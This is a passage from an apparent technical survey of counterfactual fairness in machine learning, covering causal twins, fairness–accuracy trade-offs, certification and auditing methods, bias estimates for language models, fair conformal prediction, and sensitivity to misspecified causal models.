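A small average still allows some large individual failures. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if R is at most 0.02, no more than 20% of people can have someone within distance ε whose output differs from theirs by 0.1 or more. That is a high limit for a requirement meant to protect each individual.

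### Which outcome should a twin have?

CAPIFY and causally fair distributionally robust optimisation train on twins whose outcomes nobody has observed, so they give each twin the original person's outcome. The distributionally robust version makes this assumption explicit by assigning an infinite cost to changing a person's outcome.

The assumption is false in the linear simulation, where the chance of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−(X₁ + X₂))) and X₁ + X₂ equals S + U₂. Someone with S = 0 and U₂ = 0 has a 50% chance of repaying, and their twin has a 73% chance. If the person defaulted, the training data will include a twin who also defaulted, although the twin might well have repaid.

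Zhou and colleagues defend sharing a person's outcome with their twin. They accept that the best prediction may differ between the two, but a counterfactually fair classifier has to give both the same prediction, and sharing the outcome leads it to the best compromise. In the simulation, half the people with U₂ = 0 have S = 0 and repay 50% of the time, and the other half repay 73% of the time. If every outcome counts for both twins, the classifier learns the average, about 62%. If 80% of the population had S = 0, it would learn 55%.

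Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor averages the best unrestricted predictions for a person and their twin, weighted by how common each value of S is. They assume that S is independent of the noise terms and that a person's features determine their noise. Causal adversarial training at radius zero has the same solution, because considering only fair classifiers does not raise the lowest achievable worst-case loss, by the earlier argument about halfway scores, and a fair classifier's worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss.

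So using the original outcome doesn't require believing that the twin would have had it. But it does make the predictions wrong for both groups. A lender that relies on the 62% figure will be too optimistic about applicants with S = 0 and too pessimistic about their twins. If S has a real effect on repayment, more of the loans to applicants with S = 0 will fail than the lender expects. If the recorded outcomes are themselves biased, the average keeps part of that bias.

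In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained on a different outcome, one simulated without any effects of the protected attribute. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models and simulated each one twice, once unchanged and once with all those effects removed. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the outcomes of the second simulation from the data of the first. Given a new dataset, the transformer predicts what the outcomes would be without those effects, and users don't have to supply a causal model.

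In our two-feature model, removing the effects of S would give everyone the repayment chances that people with S = 0 have now. The person and the twin with U₂ = 0 would both get 50%, not 62%. If we gave everyone the chances of people with S = 1, both would get 73%. All three predictors are counterfactually fair, but a lender using them would approve very different numbers of people. Real data don't include outcomes without the effects of S, so Robertson and colleagues can compare the predictions with the intended target only in simulations.

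### The accuracy cost of exact fairness

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy any exactly fair predictor has to give up. For predictions with squared error, the smallest possible increase in average loss is

(the variance of S) × (the average, over noise terms, of the squared difference between the twins' expected outcomes)

The loss of accuracy is zero if S makes no difference to the outcome once we know the noise terms, even if S has large effects on the features. The loss also depends on group sizes. With two equal groups, the variance of S is 0.25. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the variance is 0.09 and the loss falls by almost two thirds.

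For classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the fairness requirement raises the lowest possible loss by the mutual information between S and the outcome given the noise terms. This measures how much learning S would improve our prediction for someone whose noise terms we already knew. In the linear simulation, the lowest possible loss is about 0.57 without the requirement and 0.59 with it. Approving everyone with S + U₂ above 0 is correct about 70.5% of the time, while the best fair rule, which approves everyone with U₂ above −0.5, is correct about 68% of the time.

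CAPIFY reached 62% accuracy in this simulation with 15% twin violations, and causally fair distributionally robust optimisation reached 66% with 3%. Both were less accurate and less fair than the best fair rule, so fairness between twins did not require most of CAPIFY's loss of accuracy. We can't repeat this calculation for Adult or COMPAS, because nobody knows the best possible predictor or the true twins.

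A lender could also skip fair training and average an ordinary classifier's predictions for each applicant and their twin. Zhou and colleagues compared this with two other exactly fair methods on four simulated tasks, and averaging had the lowest error. Averaging doesn't protect against small changes in the noise terms, so a lender that wanted the same answer throughout the neighbourhood would still need a robustness penalty.

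Averaging also works less well when the twins are only estimates. An estimated twin may not resemble anyone in the training data, so the classifier may predict its outcome poorly. Zhou and colleagues recommend training on the estimated twins as well, giving each the outcome of the original person, before averaging. They tested this on simulated records modelled on the law school survey, with gender as the protected attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. Their method had lower error and smaller gaps between the predictions for twins than the two earlier methods they tested. Ordinary training had the lowest error but the largest gaps.

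If we redraw the noise instead of holding it fixed, as in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, we can train the model without individual twins. Its predictions only have to satisfy demographic parity among people with the same inferred background variable.

There are usually no causal equations for computing an image's twin. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) instead uses an image generator to produce a version of each picture with the protected attribute changed. The study compares adding these pictures to the training data with adding a penalty when the classifier's predictions for the original and altered pictures differ. For both methods, the researchers chose the fairest model that kept at least 98% of the accuracy of ordinary training. If ordinary training reached 95.0%, for example, they considered only models with at least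 93.1% accuracy.

Going by the rounded figures in the tables, neither CAPIFY nor causally fair distributionally robust optimisation would have met that strict limit on Adult or COMPAS. Even in the linear simulation, the best fair rule keeps only about 97% of the accuracy of the best unrestricted rule.

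## How can the guarantee be checked for a trained classifier?

Training for fairness doesn't guarantee fairness, so a lender still has to check the trained classifier. The best result would be a certificate, a proof that the classifier gives the same answer throughout one applicant's neighbourhood. Tools that certify robustness already prove this for small changes to the recorded features, and we can reuse them if we know the causal model.

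Let h be the classifier and F the causal equations, which turn a protected value s and noise terms u into recorded features. Joining them gives h(F(s, u)), a classifier that takes noise terms as its input. Checking an applicant then takes three steps:

1. Solve the causal equations for the applicant's noise terms u.
2. For each protected value s, prove that h(F(s, u′)) is the same for every u′ within Δ of u.
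3. Check that the answers for the different values of s agree.

The second step is an ordinary robustness problem, because s stays fixed while u′ varies. It needs one proof per protected value, so the number of proofs grows quickly when a lender protects several attributes together. Two sexes, five racial categories and six age bands give 60 balls to check for each applicant. For a continuous attribute, a single proof has to cover the whole range of s.

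If the causal equations are linear, they can be merged into the first layer of a neural network without making it larger. It is still important to analyse the equations and the network together. The tools that need the least computation use interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with a range and follows the ranges through the calculation. Take the person in the two-feature model with S = 0, U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.7, and the rule X₁ + X₂ − S > 1. Suppose each noise term can change by up to 0.15. The score equals U₂, so it stays between 0.55 and 0.85 and the lender always refuses. But if we first calculate a separate range for each feature, X₁ runs from 0.35 to 0.65 and X₂ from −0.1 to 0.5, and the score seems able to reach 1.15. The separate ranges ignore that raising U₁ lowers X₂ by as much as it raises X₁. The tool would then fail to certify someone whose answer can't change, so a missing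 certificate is not evidence of unfairness.

### Randomised smoothing

Proof tools of this kind have to see inside the classifier. Randomised smoothing, which we met earlier, only needs to run it on randomly altered copies of an input and take the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how large a change this majority answer can withstand. If the random changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and one answer comes up with probability p above one half, it stays the majority answer everywhere within

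R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that has a share p of the standard normal distribution below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from finding the worst-case classifier with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics that Yeom and Fredrikson also use. Among all classifiers that give an answer with probability p at some point, a classifier with a flat boundary has the probability that falls fastest as we move away. At distance r, its probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

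To certify a neighbourhood, we apply the random changes to the noise terms and repeat the calculation for each twin. With σ = 0.5, the lender's first rule, X₁ + X₂ > 1, refuses the person above in 73% of copies, which gives a radius of 0.3. It approves the twin in 92% of copies, which gives a radius of 0.7. Both answers are robust, but they differ, so there is no certificate for the neighbourhood.

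The lender could also draw S at random for each copy. All the twins then share the same pool of copies, so the smoothed classifier always gives them the same answer. In this example it approves 60% of copies, and the formula guarantees approval within 0.12 of each twin. Approval in fact holds up to 0.2, but the formula gives a smaller distance because it assumes the worst possible classifier.

Yeom and Fredrikson give a single bound that holds for everyone, rather than a radius that varies from person to person. They prove that the smoothed probabilities of any yes-or-no classifier change by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance, or about 0.8 when σ is 0.5. They work with recorded features and can give each one its own weight w by setting the variance of its random changes to 1/(2πw). A protected attribute should have weight zero, which would require infinite variance. If the attribute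 has only a few values, drawing one at random has the same effect.

The experiments used smoothed neural networks trained on four datasets. With normally distributed changes, the networks were about as accurate as logistic regression or better. On a dataset of brain recordings, smoothing lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points from the original network's 96.6%, while logistic regression reached 82.2%. However, these figures come from taking the majority answer, so only the individual radii still apply.

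Smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier, so the lender has to use that version instead of the original for real decisions. The lender also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Yeom and Fredrikson used 100,000 samples for each input, which keeps the sampling error in the bound below 0.01 for any given pair of people with a probability of about 99.98%.

### Proofs that cover everybody

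A certificate for one applicant doesn't cover any other. The lender could certify each applicant on arrival, or try to prove a guarantee for all possible applicants in advance. As we saw, no useful yes-or-no classifier is constant on every neighbourhood of positive radius. Proofs that cover all applicants therefore either limit how far two people's scores can differ, or compare only people who differ in their protected attributes.

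John and colleagues checked the guarantee for linear and kernel models in 2020. Benussi, Patane and colleagues extended the check to neural networks in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022). This is harder than checking ordinary robustness because neither person is known in advance. They write out two copies of the network, one for each person, and look for the two people within distance ε of each other whose outputs differ most.

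The calculation is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A common type of network unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so one yes-or-no variable can record which case applies. For curved functions, the program uses straight segments just above and below the curve. The solver keeps an upper and a lower limit on the largest difference and gradually brings them together. If it runs out of time, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee.

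The tests covered networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units and allowed 180 seconds for each. Although the networks had been trained without the sensitive features, the largest difference in output at a distance of 0.25 was above 0.5 for every one of them, enough to put two similar people on opposite sides of a cut-off. One of the distances used allows for correlations between features. For that distance, the method replaces the set of similar people with a box that contains it, and with n features the box admits pairs up to √n times too far apart. A small difference still proves fairness, but a large one proves unfairness only if the pair that produced it is within the allowed distance.

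Benussi and colleagues also trained networks against the worst cases the solver found, which took about three hours per network. For networks with more than one hidden layer, they report certified fairness better than SenSR's by an average factor of 27,739. A ratio that large probably means some of the differences were almost zero.

### Certifying a representation

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) splits the work between two organisations, a data producer and a data consumer. The producer trains an encoder to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, with nearly the same list for similar people. It then computes the largest distance between a person's list and that of anyone similar. The consumer only has to prove that its classifier gives the same answer for every list within that distance of the person's, and it can do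 this without knowing how "similar" was defined or seeing the original record.

The encoder had one hidden layer of 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. In one test, people counted as similar if their numerical features were close. On the Adult census data, the share of people with a certificate rose from 59.0% to 97.8%, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.4%. On COMPAS, the share rose from 32.1% to 79.0%, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.4%. A certificate for Adult took about 0.3 seconds.

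These similar people aren't causal twins, but the method suits a causal model well. If the encoder just outputs a person's unprotected noise terms, all of that person's twins get the same list. The guarantee then requires only ordinary robustness within Δ on that list, and the producer has nothing to train. However, Ruoss and colleagues note that the arrangement fails if the producer deliberately builds a discriminatory encoder.

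### Newer verifiers

These networks were tiny, and much of the later research has tried to reduce the computation that proofs require. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, introduced an approximation that exponentially reduces the computation needed to certify fairness for one person. They argue that the earlier focus on proofs about everybody had held the field back. Others continued to work on such proofs. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) divides the possible inputs into parts and removes the units that stay inactive within each part, which leaves a smaller network to analyse. For each part, it looks for either a proof or a counterexample, meaning two similar people whom the network treats differently. Biswas and Rajan tested it on 25 real-world networks. *CertiFair*, by Khedr and Shoukry, also looks for either a proof or a counterexample.

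Two papers from 2025 go beyond a pass-or-fail check. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) starts from a pair that violates fairness and measures the severity of the violation by the number of distinct clusters of outcomes the network can produce when only protected attributes change. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds certification into training, because verifying an unfair network doesn't make it fairer.

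*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which joins two copies of a network that share all their unprotected inputs and searches for a case where their answers differ. It runs the network on an example, records which units were active, and then solves for an input that would activate a different combination. If it exhausts every combination without finding a difference, it has proved that none exists. If it runs out of time first, it reports the result as inconclusive.

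PyFair gives both copies the same unprotected inputs, so it changes only the protected attribute. As we saw, that test can pass an unfair rule and fail a fair one. To fix this, both copies can be given the same noise terms, with the causal equations computing each copy's features. A complete search that found no violation would then prove counterfactual fairness for everybody the causal model allows. This check corresponds to a radius of zero, so a useful classifier can pass it.

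*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* needs only the causal graph. Its method removes every feature that the protected attribute affects, runs the classifier on the remaining features, and compares the result with the original answer. In its example, a married man with a PhD has a 60% chance of a loan. To check what would happen if he were divorced, the method drops his income and work experience but keeps his degree and test score, and the chance is still 60%. This avoids computing a twin, but the classifier must be able to handle missing features, and in the lender's model only gender would remain.

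### Tests that search for violations

A test can show that a classifier is unfair by finding people it treats unfairly, but finding none doesn't show that it is fair. Some tests generate the comparisons they need. FlipTest (2019) uses a generative network to produce stand-ins for twins, and Maity and colleagues' 2021 test follows gradients from each person towards a similar one who gets a different output.

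Castiglione and colleagues wanted to avoid using generated people, who may not resemble anyone real. Their condition for unfairness depends on how each feature responds to the protected attribute, which normally takes a causal model to work out. Their test, fAux, estimates this with an auxiliary model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. It treats the direction in which that prediction rises fastest as the direction in which the attribute moves the features. If the classifier's output also changes along that direction, the test flags the person.

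fAux reportedly performs well on data with known amounts of bias, but its approximation can fail badly. In our two-feature model, changing S from 0 to 1 moves (X₁, X₂) by (2, −1). The log-odds that S is 1, given the features, are 3X₁ + X₂ − 2.5, so a perfect auxiliary model's prediction would rise fastest in the direction (3, 1). fAux would therefore flag the rule X₁ + 2X₂ > 1, which treats all twins alike. It would pass the score X₁ − 3X₂, even though twins' scores differ by 5. The two directions match if, among people with the same value of S, the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, a flag from fAux is a reason to investigate further, not proof of unfairness.

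An audit measures how common violations are. With a known causal model, the lender can draw a random sample of applicants, compute their twins and count how many get a different answer. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, turns that count into a range that contains the true share with at least a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If the lender finds no violations among n applicants, the upper end of the range is

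1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This is 7.1% for 50 applicants and 0.37% for 1,000. Even 0.37% could include most of a small minority, so the lender should also sample each group separately.

For a positive radius, the lender can combine tests with proofs. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, a search finds a different answer in the neighbourhoods of 30, a verifier certifies 940, and the other 30 remain undecided. Between 3% and 6% of the sample are in the unfair area. With sampling error, the range for all applicants is about 2% to 8%.

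### Language models

Auditors usually have no causal equations for a piece of text, so they produce a counterfactual by rewriting it. Garg and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name counterfactual token fairness. If we replace a word for one group, such as "gay", with a word for another, such as "straight", the text classifier's score should barely change.

Proving the guarantee isn't feasible for large language models. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers need access to a model's internals and lose precision as networks grow. Smoothing doesn't need that access, but an earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), says a smoothed model takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original. It also argues that checking for fairness on every prompt is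 futile, since some prompt will always produce a biased answer.

Chaudhary and colleagues therefore estimate how often bias occurs. They start with prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, such as a request to finish a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. They add the same randomly drawn text to the beginning of each prompt, collect the model's responses, and use a program to check whether the responses differ in a biased way. After 50 draws, they use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range for the probability of an unbiased result. They call this range a certificate, but it only estimates a frequency and doesn't prove anything about a particular prompt.

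The table shows their results for gender bias, averaged over 250 sets of prompts. The last column shows results with text designed to get around a model's safety training. All these models are now several generations old.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Range with random text | Range with text meant to defeat safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
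| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The five models look equally fair in the first column, but the last column shows how much they differ under pressure. No range can begin above 93%, because that is the lower limit when all 50 draws are unbiased. To show that a model is unbiased at least 99% of the time, an auditor would need 368 draws without a failure. The program used to detect bias is a larger source of doubt, since it matched human judgement in only 76% of cases. Some models also scored well by refusing to respond.

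### What a rewritten prompt leaves out

Suppose a bank gives a language model a description of the man with education 1 and income 1, and an auditor changes "he" to "she". This edit changes only the protected attribute, as PyFair does. To describe the man's causal twin, who has education 0 and income −2, the auditor would also have to change the education and income, and would need causal equations to know by how much.

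A description may also contain less obvious signs of someone's group, such as a women's college, a first name or a dialect. If the auditor changes the stated group but leaves these in, the new prompt describes an unusual person or contradicts itself, and any change in the model's answer may come from that.

Chaudhary and colleagues exclude prompts whose right answer depends on the demographic group, such as a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the demographic information changes what a correct response requires, following a policy developed with domain experts. This labelling is roughly like choosing which paths in a causal model are unfair, except that the choice is made separately for each pair.

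A language model's responses are also partly random. In a causal twin the noise terms stay fixed, which suggests that the model's random draws should stay fixed too when we change the prompt. According to Beckers (2026), some researchers use a definition of a model's counterfactual output that requires access to its sampling method, which the companies behind the most popular commercial models don't provide. Beckers argues that a simpler definition is the general one, and that the stricter one adds an assumption that is useful only for some purposes. Audits like Chaudhary and colleagues' sample each response separately, so two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance.

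### Giving twins the same set of answers

A model that fails the check may still be usable if it returns several possible answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of answers that contains the correct one for a chosen share of people, such as 90%. The method scores how badly each candidate answer fits the prediction, and uses people with known outcomes to find the threshold that 90% of correct answers score below. The set for a new person contains every candidate that scores below that threshold.

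A student and their counterfactual twin can get different prediction sets. Suppose a law school predicts a standardised first-year grade of 0.2 for the student and −0.5 for the twin, and the threshold allows errors of up to 1.42. The student's set runs from −1.22 to 1.62 and the twin's from −1.92 to 0.92. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* scores each candidate grade against both predictions and averages the scores. Since the same two predictions are used for both twins, they get the same set, centred on −0.15. The 90% guarantee still holds because the threshold is recalculated from the averaged scores. The proof assumes that a person's features determine their noise terms and that the protected attribute is independent of those terms.

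The experiments measured how much two twins' sets differed, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for no overlap. On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, the new method reduced this figure from 0.41 to 0, while the average length of the sets rose from 2.85 to 3.11. Combining the twins' separate sets also gave 0, but with an average length of 3.57. Training a fair predictor first and then applying ordinary conformal prediction gave slightly shorter sets than the new method, averaging about 2.96, but it requires retraining the model. The new method leaves the original predictions unchanged, so a school that admitted students on the single predicted grade would still treat twins differently. The 90% is an average over everyone, and the share can be lower in one group than in another.

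All these figures come from twins computed with the same causal model that the experiment treated as true. When the researchers added random errors to the noise terms, the twins' sets no longer matched exactly, and the figure for the law school data rose from 0 to 0.03. In a simulated task with ten possible answers, the figure rose to 0.26, compared with 0.64 for ordinary conformal prediction.

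## What is left of the guarantee when the causal model is unknown or wrong?

So far we have computed twins from causal equations that we took as given. A real lender has to get its equations from data, experts or both, and some questions about twins cannot be answered from any data.

### Two models that no data can tell apart

In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues adapt a textbook example with three features, of which V₁ is protected. U₁ and U₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U₃ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to N. The first two features are

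V₁ = U₁, V₂ = V₁ × (1 − U₂)

The third depends on whether the first two are equal:

- If V₁ = V₂, then V₃ = U₃.
- If V₁ ≠ V₂, then V₃ = V₂ when U₃ is 0, and V₃ = V₁ otherwise.

A second model is the same except that V₃ = N − U₃ when V₁ = V₂.

For the person (1, 0, 0), the first two features differ and V₃ equals V₂, so U₃ must be 0. To find the twin, we set V₁ to 0, which makes V₂ 0 as well. The first two features are now equal, so the twin is (0, 0, 0) in the first model and (0, 0, N) in the second.

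Both models have the same causal graph. They also produce the same data, because N − U₃ takes each value from 0 to N as often as U₃ does. For the same reason, an experimenter who sets V₁ or V₂ gets the same results from both models. To tell the models apart, we would have to see the same person under both values of V₁.

We can replace N − U₃ with any other reshuffling of the numbers from 0 to N, and the data still won't change. So the twin's third feature could be any of these numbers.

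The example is unusual because some people's features don't determine their noise. Someone with (1, 0, 1) could have any U₃ from 1 to N. But the problem can arise even when each person's noise is exactly recoverable. In Silva's example, a feature equals U in one group and either U or −U in the other. Each person's noise is recoverable there, but the data still can't determine who their twin is.

Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that estimating a causal fair distance requires knowing the true structural equations, no matter how much data we have. This is slightly too strong, because knowing only the form of the equations can be enough.

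### Assumptions that make twins learnable

The usual assumption is additive noise, which means each feature is a function of its causes plus its noise term. If the model is also linear and the protected attribute is independent of all the noise terms, we can find twins from group averages. Men in the lender's model average one unit more education than women and three units more income. The noise averages the same in both groups, so these gaps must be the effects of gender, and we get a man's twin by subtracting 1 from his education and 3 from his income. We don't need to know whether education affects income or the reverse.

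Assuming additive noise rules out Silva's alternative, in which someone with a high value has a counterfactual twin with a low one. Data can sometimes refute this assumption but can never confirm it, because both of Silva's models fit the same data.

Pay gaps often break the assumption. Suppose being a woman lowers a person's pay by 20%, and men average $50,000 and women $40,000. An additive model would subtract $10,000 from every man's pay. The twin of a man who earns $100,000 would then earn $90,000 instead of the correct $80,000, and the twin of a man who earns $20,000 would earn $10,000 instead of $16,000. In this case an analyst can detect the error, because men's pay is more spread out than women's, and can fix it by taking logarithms.

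Other social data are harder to model. A count of previous convictions can't fall below zero, an exam has a maximum mark, and home ownership is yes or no, so adding continuous noise to an average can't produce them. Two broader classes of model cover some further cases. Location-scale models let the causes also change the spread of the noise, and post-nonlinear models transform the sum of the average and the noise.

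Most results also assume no hidden common causes, but social data often have them. Parents pass on both their ethnicity and their wealth, and religion can affect both marriage and schooling. Selection can distort estimates too. If low-income women are less likely than low-income men to apply for loans, the income gap among applicants will be smaller than the gap that gender causes.

### How a radius absorbs errors

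Robustness can compensate for a slightly wrong causal model. Let t be a person's true twin and t̂ the lender's estimate of that twin. Suppose t is within r of t̂, and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within r of t̂. Then t and t̂ get the same answer. If the person also gets that answer, the classifier treats the person and their true twin alike, even though the lender knows only t̂.

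The argument requires a distance the lender can calculate, such as the causal fair distance of its estimated model. The estimated neighbourhood of radius r contains a ball around every estimated twin, so an answer that is constant throughout that neighbourhood meets both conditions.

In the earlier two-feature case, the lender believes that S raises X₁ by 2, but the true effect is 2.1. For the person with S = 0, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = 0.2, the lender computes a twin with X₁ = 2.5 and X₂ = −0.8. The true twin has X₁ = 2.6 and X₂ = −0.9. Under the lender's equations, the person has U₁ = 0.5 and the true twin has U₁ = 0.6, while both have U₂ = 0.7, so the error is 0.1. The model is linear, so the error is the same for everyone, and a radius of 0.1 covers every true twin.

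The lender can then use the unfair area to limit how many people get a different answer from their true twin. Anyone outside the estimated unfair area at radius 0.1 gets the same answer as their true twin. For the rule that approves people with X₁ + 2X₂ above 1, this area contains about 7% of people, so at most about 7% can get a different answer. The actual figure is 1.6%. The lender can't protect everyone this way, because no useful yes-or-no classifier has an unfair area of zero at a positive radius.

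The lender can often estimate how large r must be to cover sampling error. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a 95% range for the education gap extends about 0.09 either side of the estimate. With 100,000 of each, it extends about 0.009. If the lender also wants robustness to changes of 0.05 around the true twin, it must add 0.05 to the radius.

Leaving out an arrow does more harm, and more data won't help. Ball (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, examined missing arrows, extra arrows and hidden common causes separately, using a measure of counterfactual unfairness. If the lender leaves out the arrow from gender to income, assuming that gender affects income only through education, it will estimate that each unit of education adds 2.2 units of income instead of 2. For the man with education 1 and income 1, it will compute a twin with an income of −1.2, although the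 true twin's income is −2. The lender would need a radius of 0.8 to cover this error. An unnecessary arrow is much less harmful here, because with enough data its estimated effect will be close to zero.

The example with two indistinguishable models shows where the tolerance argument fails. If the lender picks the wrong model, its estimate of the twin of (1, 0, 0) is off by N, which can exceed any fixed radius. Rescaling V₃ to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the error is then 1, the whole range of the feature. A radius that large would stop the classifier from using V₃ at all for people whose first two features are 0.

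### Satisfying several causal models at once

If experts disagree about the causal model, we could require fairness under each model they propose. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) explains why requiring exact fairness is then too strict. Each model adds its own counterfactual twins, who must get the same prediction, and with enough models only constant classifiers satisfy them all.

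It takes only a few models. The table shows how much two of our scores change when S goes from 0 to 1 under three slightly different versions of the two-feature model.

| Effect of S on X₁ and X₂ | Change in X₁ + 2X₂ | Change in X₁ + X₂ − S |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2.1 and −1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| +2 and −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Apart from constants, the only linear scores fair under the first two versions are multiples of X₁ + X₂ − S. The only linear scores fair under all three are constants.

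Using a nonlinear score does little to avoid this problem. If we move someone with S = 0 to their twin under the first version and then back to S = 0 under the second, their X₁ falls by 0.1 and their X₂ rises by 0.1. A classifier that is fair under both versions must give this new person the same answer as the original, however many times we repeat the two steps.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. A score is approximately fair if, under every model, it differs by at most ε between a person and any twin. The score X₁ + X₂ − S meets this for all three versions with ε = 0.1. If a model gives a range of possible twins, the difference must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For training, they minimise

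ordinary loss + λ × (the sum over models of the average of max(0, difference − ε))

The second part penalises only differences larger than the tolerance. λ is increased until at least 95% of individuals meet the condition under every model. The lender needs twins only during training and can use the finished classifier without a causal model.

They tested this on the law school survey, using the two models from Kusner and colleagues' earlier work. As they reduced ε, the predictions became less accurate and approached those of a constant predictor. They also tested it on COMPAS, using two causal models that included different arrows, and there the classifiers did significantly better than a constant one even at strict settings.

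A simpler idea is to build a fair predictor for each model and average the predictors, weighting each by how plausible its model is. Russell and colleagues object that the average may be unfair under every model. For example, X₁ + 2X₂ is fair under the first version in the table, and 1.1X₁ + 2.1X₂ is fair under the second. The average of these two predictors gives twins scores that differ by 0.05 under both versions.

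The candidate models can also represent moral disagreements. Someone who thinks that hours of study should always count can supply a model in which a student's counterfactual twin keeps the same hours. But the method assumes that someone can write down the candidate models and that one of them is close to the truth.

### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause of two unprotected features makes their noise terms correlated. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) keep the graph and the additive form of the equations fixed. They set a limit on the correlation, then search within it for the correlation that makes a supposedly fair predictor most unfair. Repeating this for different limits shows how strong the hidden influence can be before the claim of fairness fails.

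Suppose that gender affects education but has no direct effect on income:

E = G + U₂, I = 2E + U₃

The lender knows the correct graph but doesn't know that family wealth affects both noise terms, giving them a correlation of ρ. If both have standard deviation 1, regressing income on education gives a slope of 2 + 0.8ρ. The lender uses income minus this slope times education as its score, believing that the score depends only on noise, but twins' scores differ by 0.8ρ. The difference is at most 0.08 if the correlation is at most 0.1, but could be 0.4 if the correlation could be 0.5.

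The lender can avoid this particular error by including gender in the regression. With ρ = 0.5, gender directly changes income by −0.5 in the fitted equation, and each unit of education adds 2.5. Both numbers are wrong, but together they give the correct total effect of 2, so the full twins are correct. Path-specific twins are still wrong, because the equation includes a direct effect that doesn't exist. The lender can't tell from the data whether there is a direct effect or a hidden common cause.

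The distance also changes, because the lender estimates the income noise as U₃ − 0.5U₂. In this model, an answer that is constant within an estimated radius of 0.05 is guaranteed to be constant only within a true radius of about 0.039.

A common cause of the protected attribute and another feature is more serious. Suppose S is ethnicity and people with S = 1 earn 3 units more on average, but 1 unit of the gap comes from inherited wealth that ethnicity doesn't cause. Subtracting 3 units from someone's income then gives the wrong twin, and including ethnicity in the regression doesn't help. Whether inherited wealth should count as part of the effect of ethnicity is a separate dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues consider only common causes of features other than the protected attribute. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* distinguishes several sources of hidden influence and bounds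 causal fairness measures for them.

In all these methods, somebody has to decide how strong the hidden influence could plausibly be, because the data can't reveal it.

### Bounds instead of twins

We can also drop assumptions about the form of the equations and ask which conclusions hold in every model that fits the data. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women own homes, gender has no hidden common causes with home ownership, and a lender approves only owners. At one extreme, everyone who would own a home as a woman would also own one as a man, and only 20% of people have a twin who gets a different answer. At the other, everyone would own a home as one gender but not the other, so everyone's twin gets a different answer. From the data, we know only that the share is between 20% and 100%. If we assume that being a man never stops anyone from owning a home, the share is exactly 20%.

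This approach is called partial identification. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies it to any data in which every recorded feature has a limited number of values. The paper allows for hidden common causes and proves that each hidden variable needs only a limited number of states to represent every possibility. For four yes-or-no features that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough. The paper's algorithm samples models that fit the data and reports the range that contains 95% of the sampled results.

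They used it to audit the COMPAS scores themselves, reducing each feature to two values and counting scores above 5 as high. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. Yet the researchers concluded that the scores were counterfactually fair with respect to race. Their graph, obtained from the data and background knowledge, had no causal path from race to the score, and they attributed the whole gap to hidden common causes.

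The results for age were less precise. For defendants under 30 with more than two previous convictions and a misdemeanour charge, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 37 percentage points.

These ranges depend on how the algorithm samples models. When two models fit the data equally well, more data can't change their relative weight, so the starting assumptions still affect which results fall within the 95%. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values instead to approximate the worst case, but these bounds can be uninformative. In the example with the twins (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, N), a lender that approves people with V₃ above N/2 would refuse the first and approve the second, so the bounds on the twin's chance of approval are 0% and 100%.

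### When the arrows are uncertain

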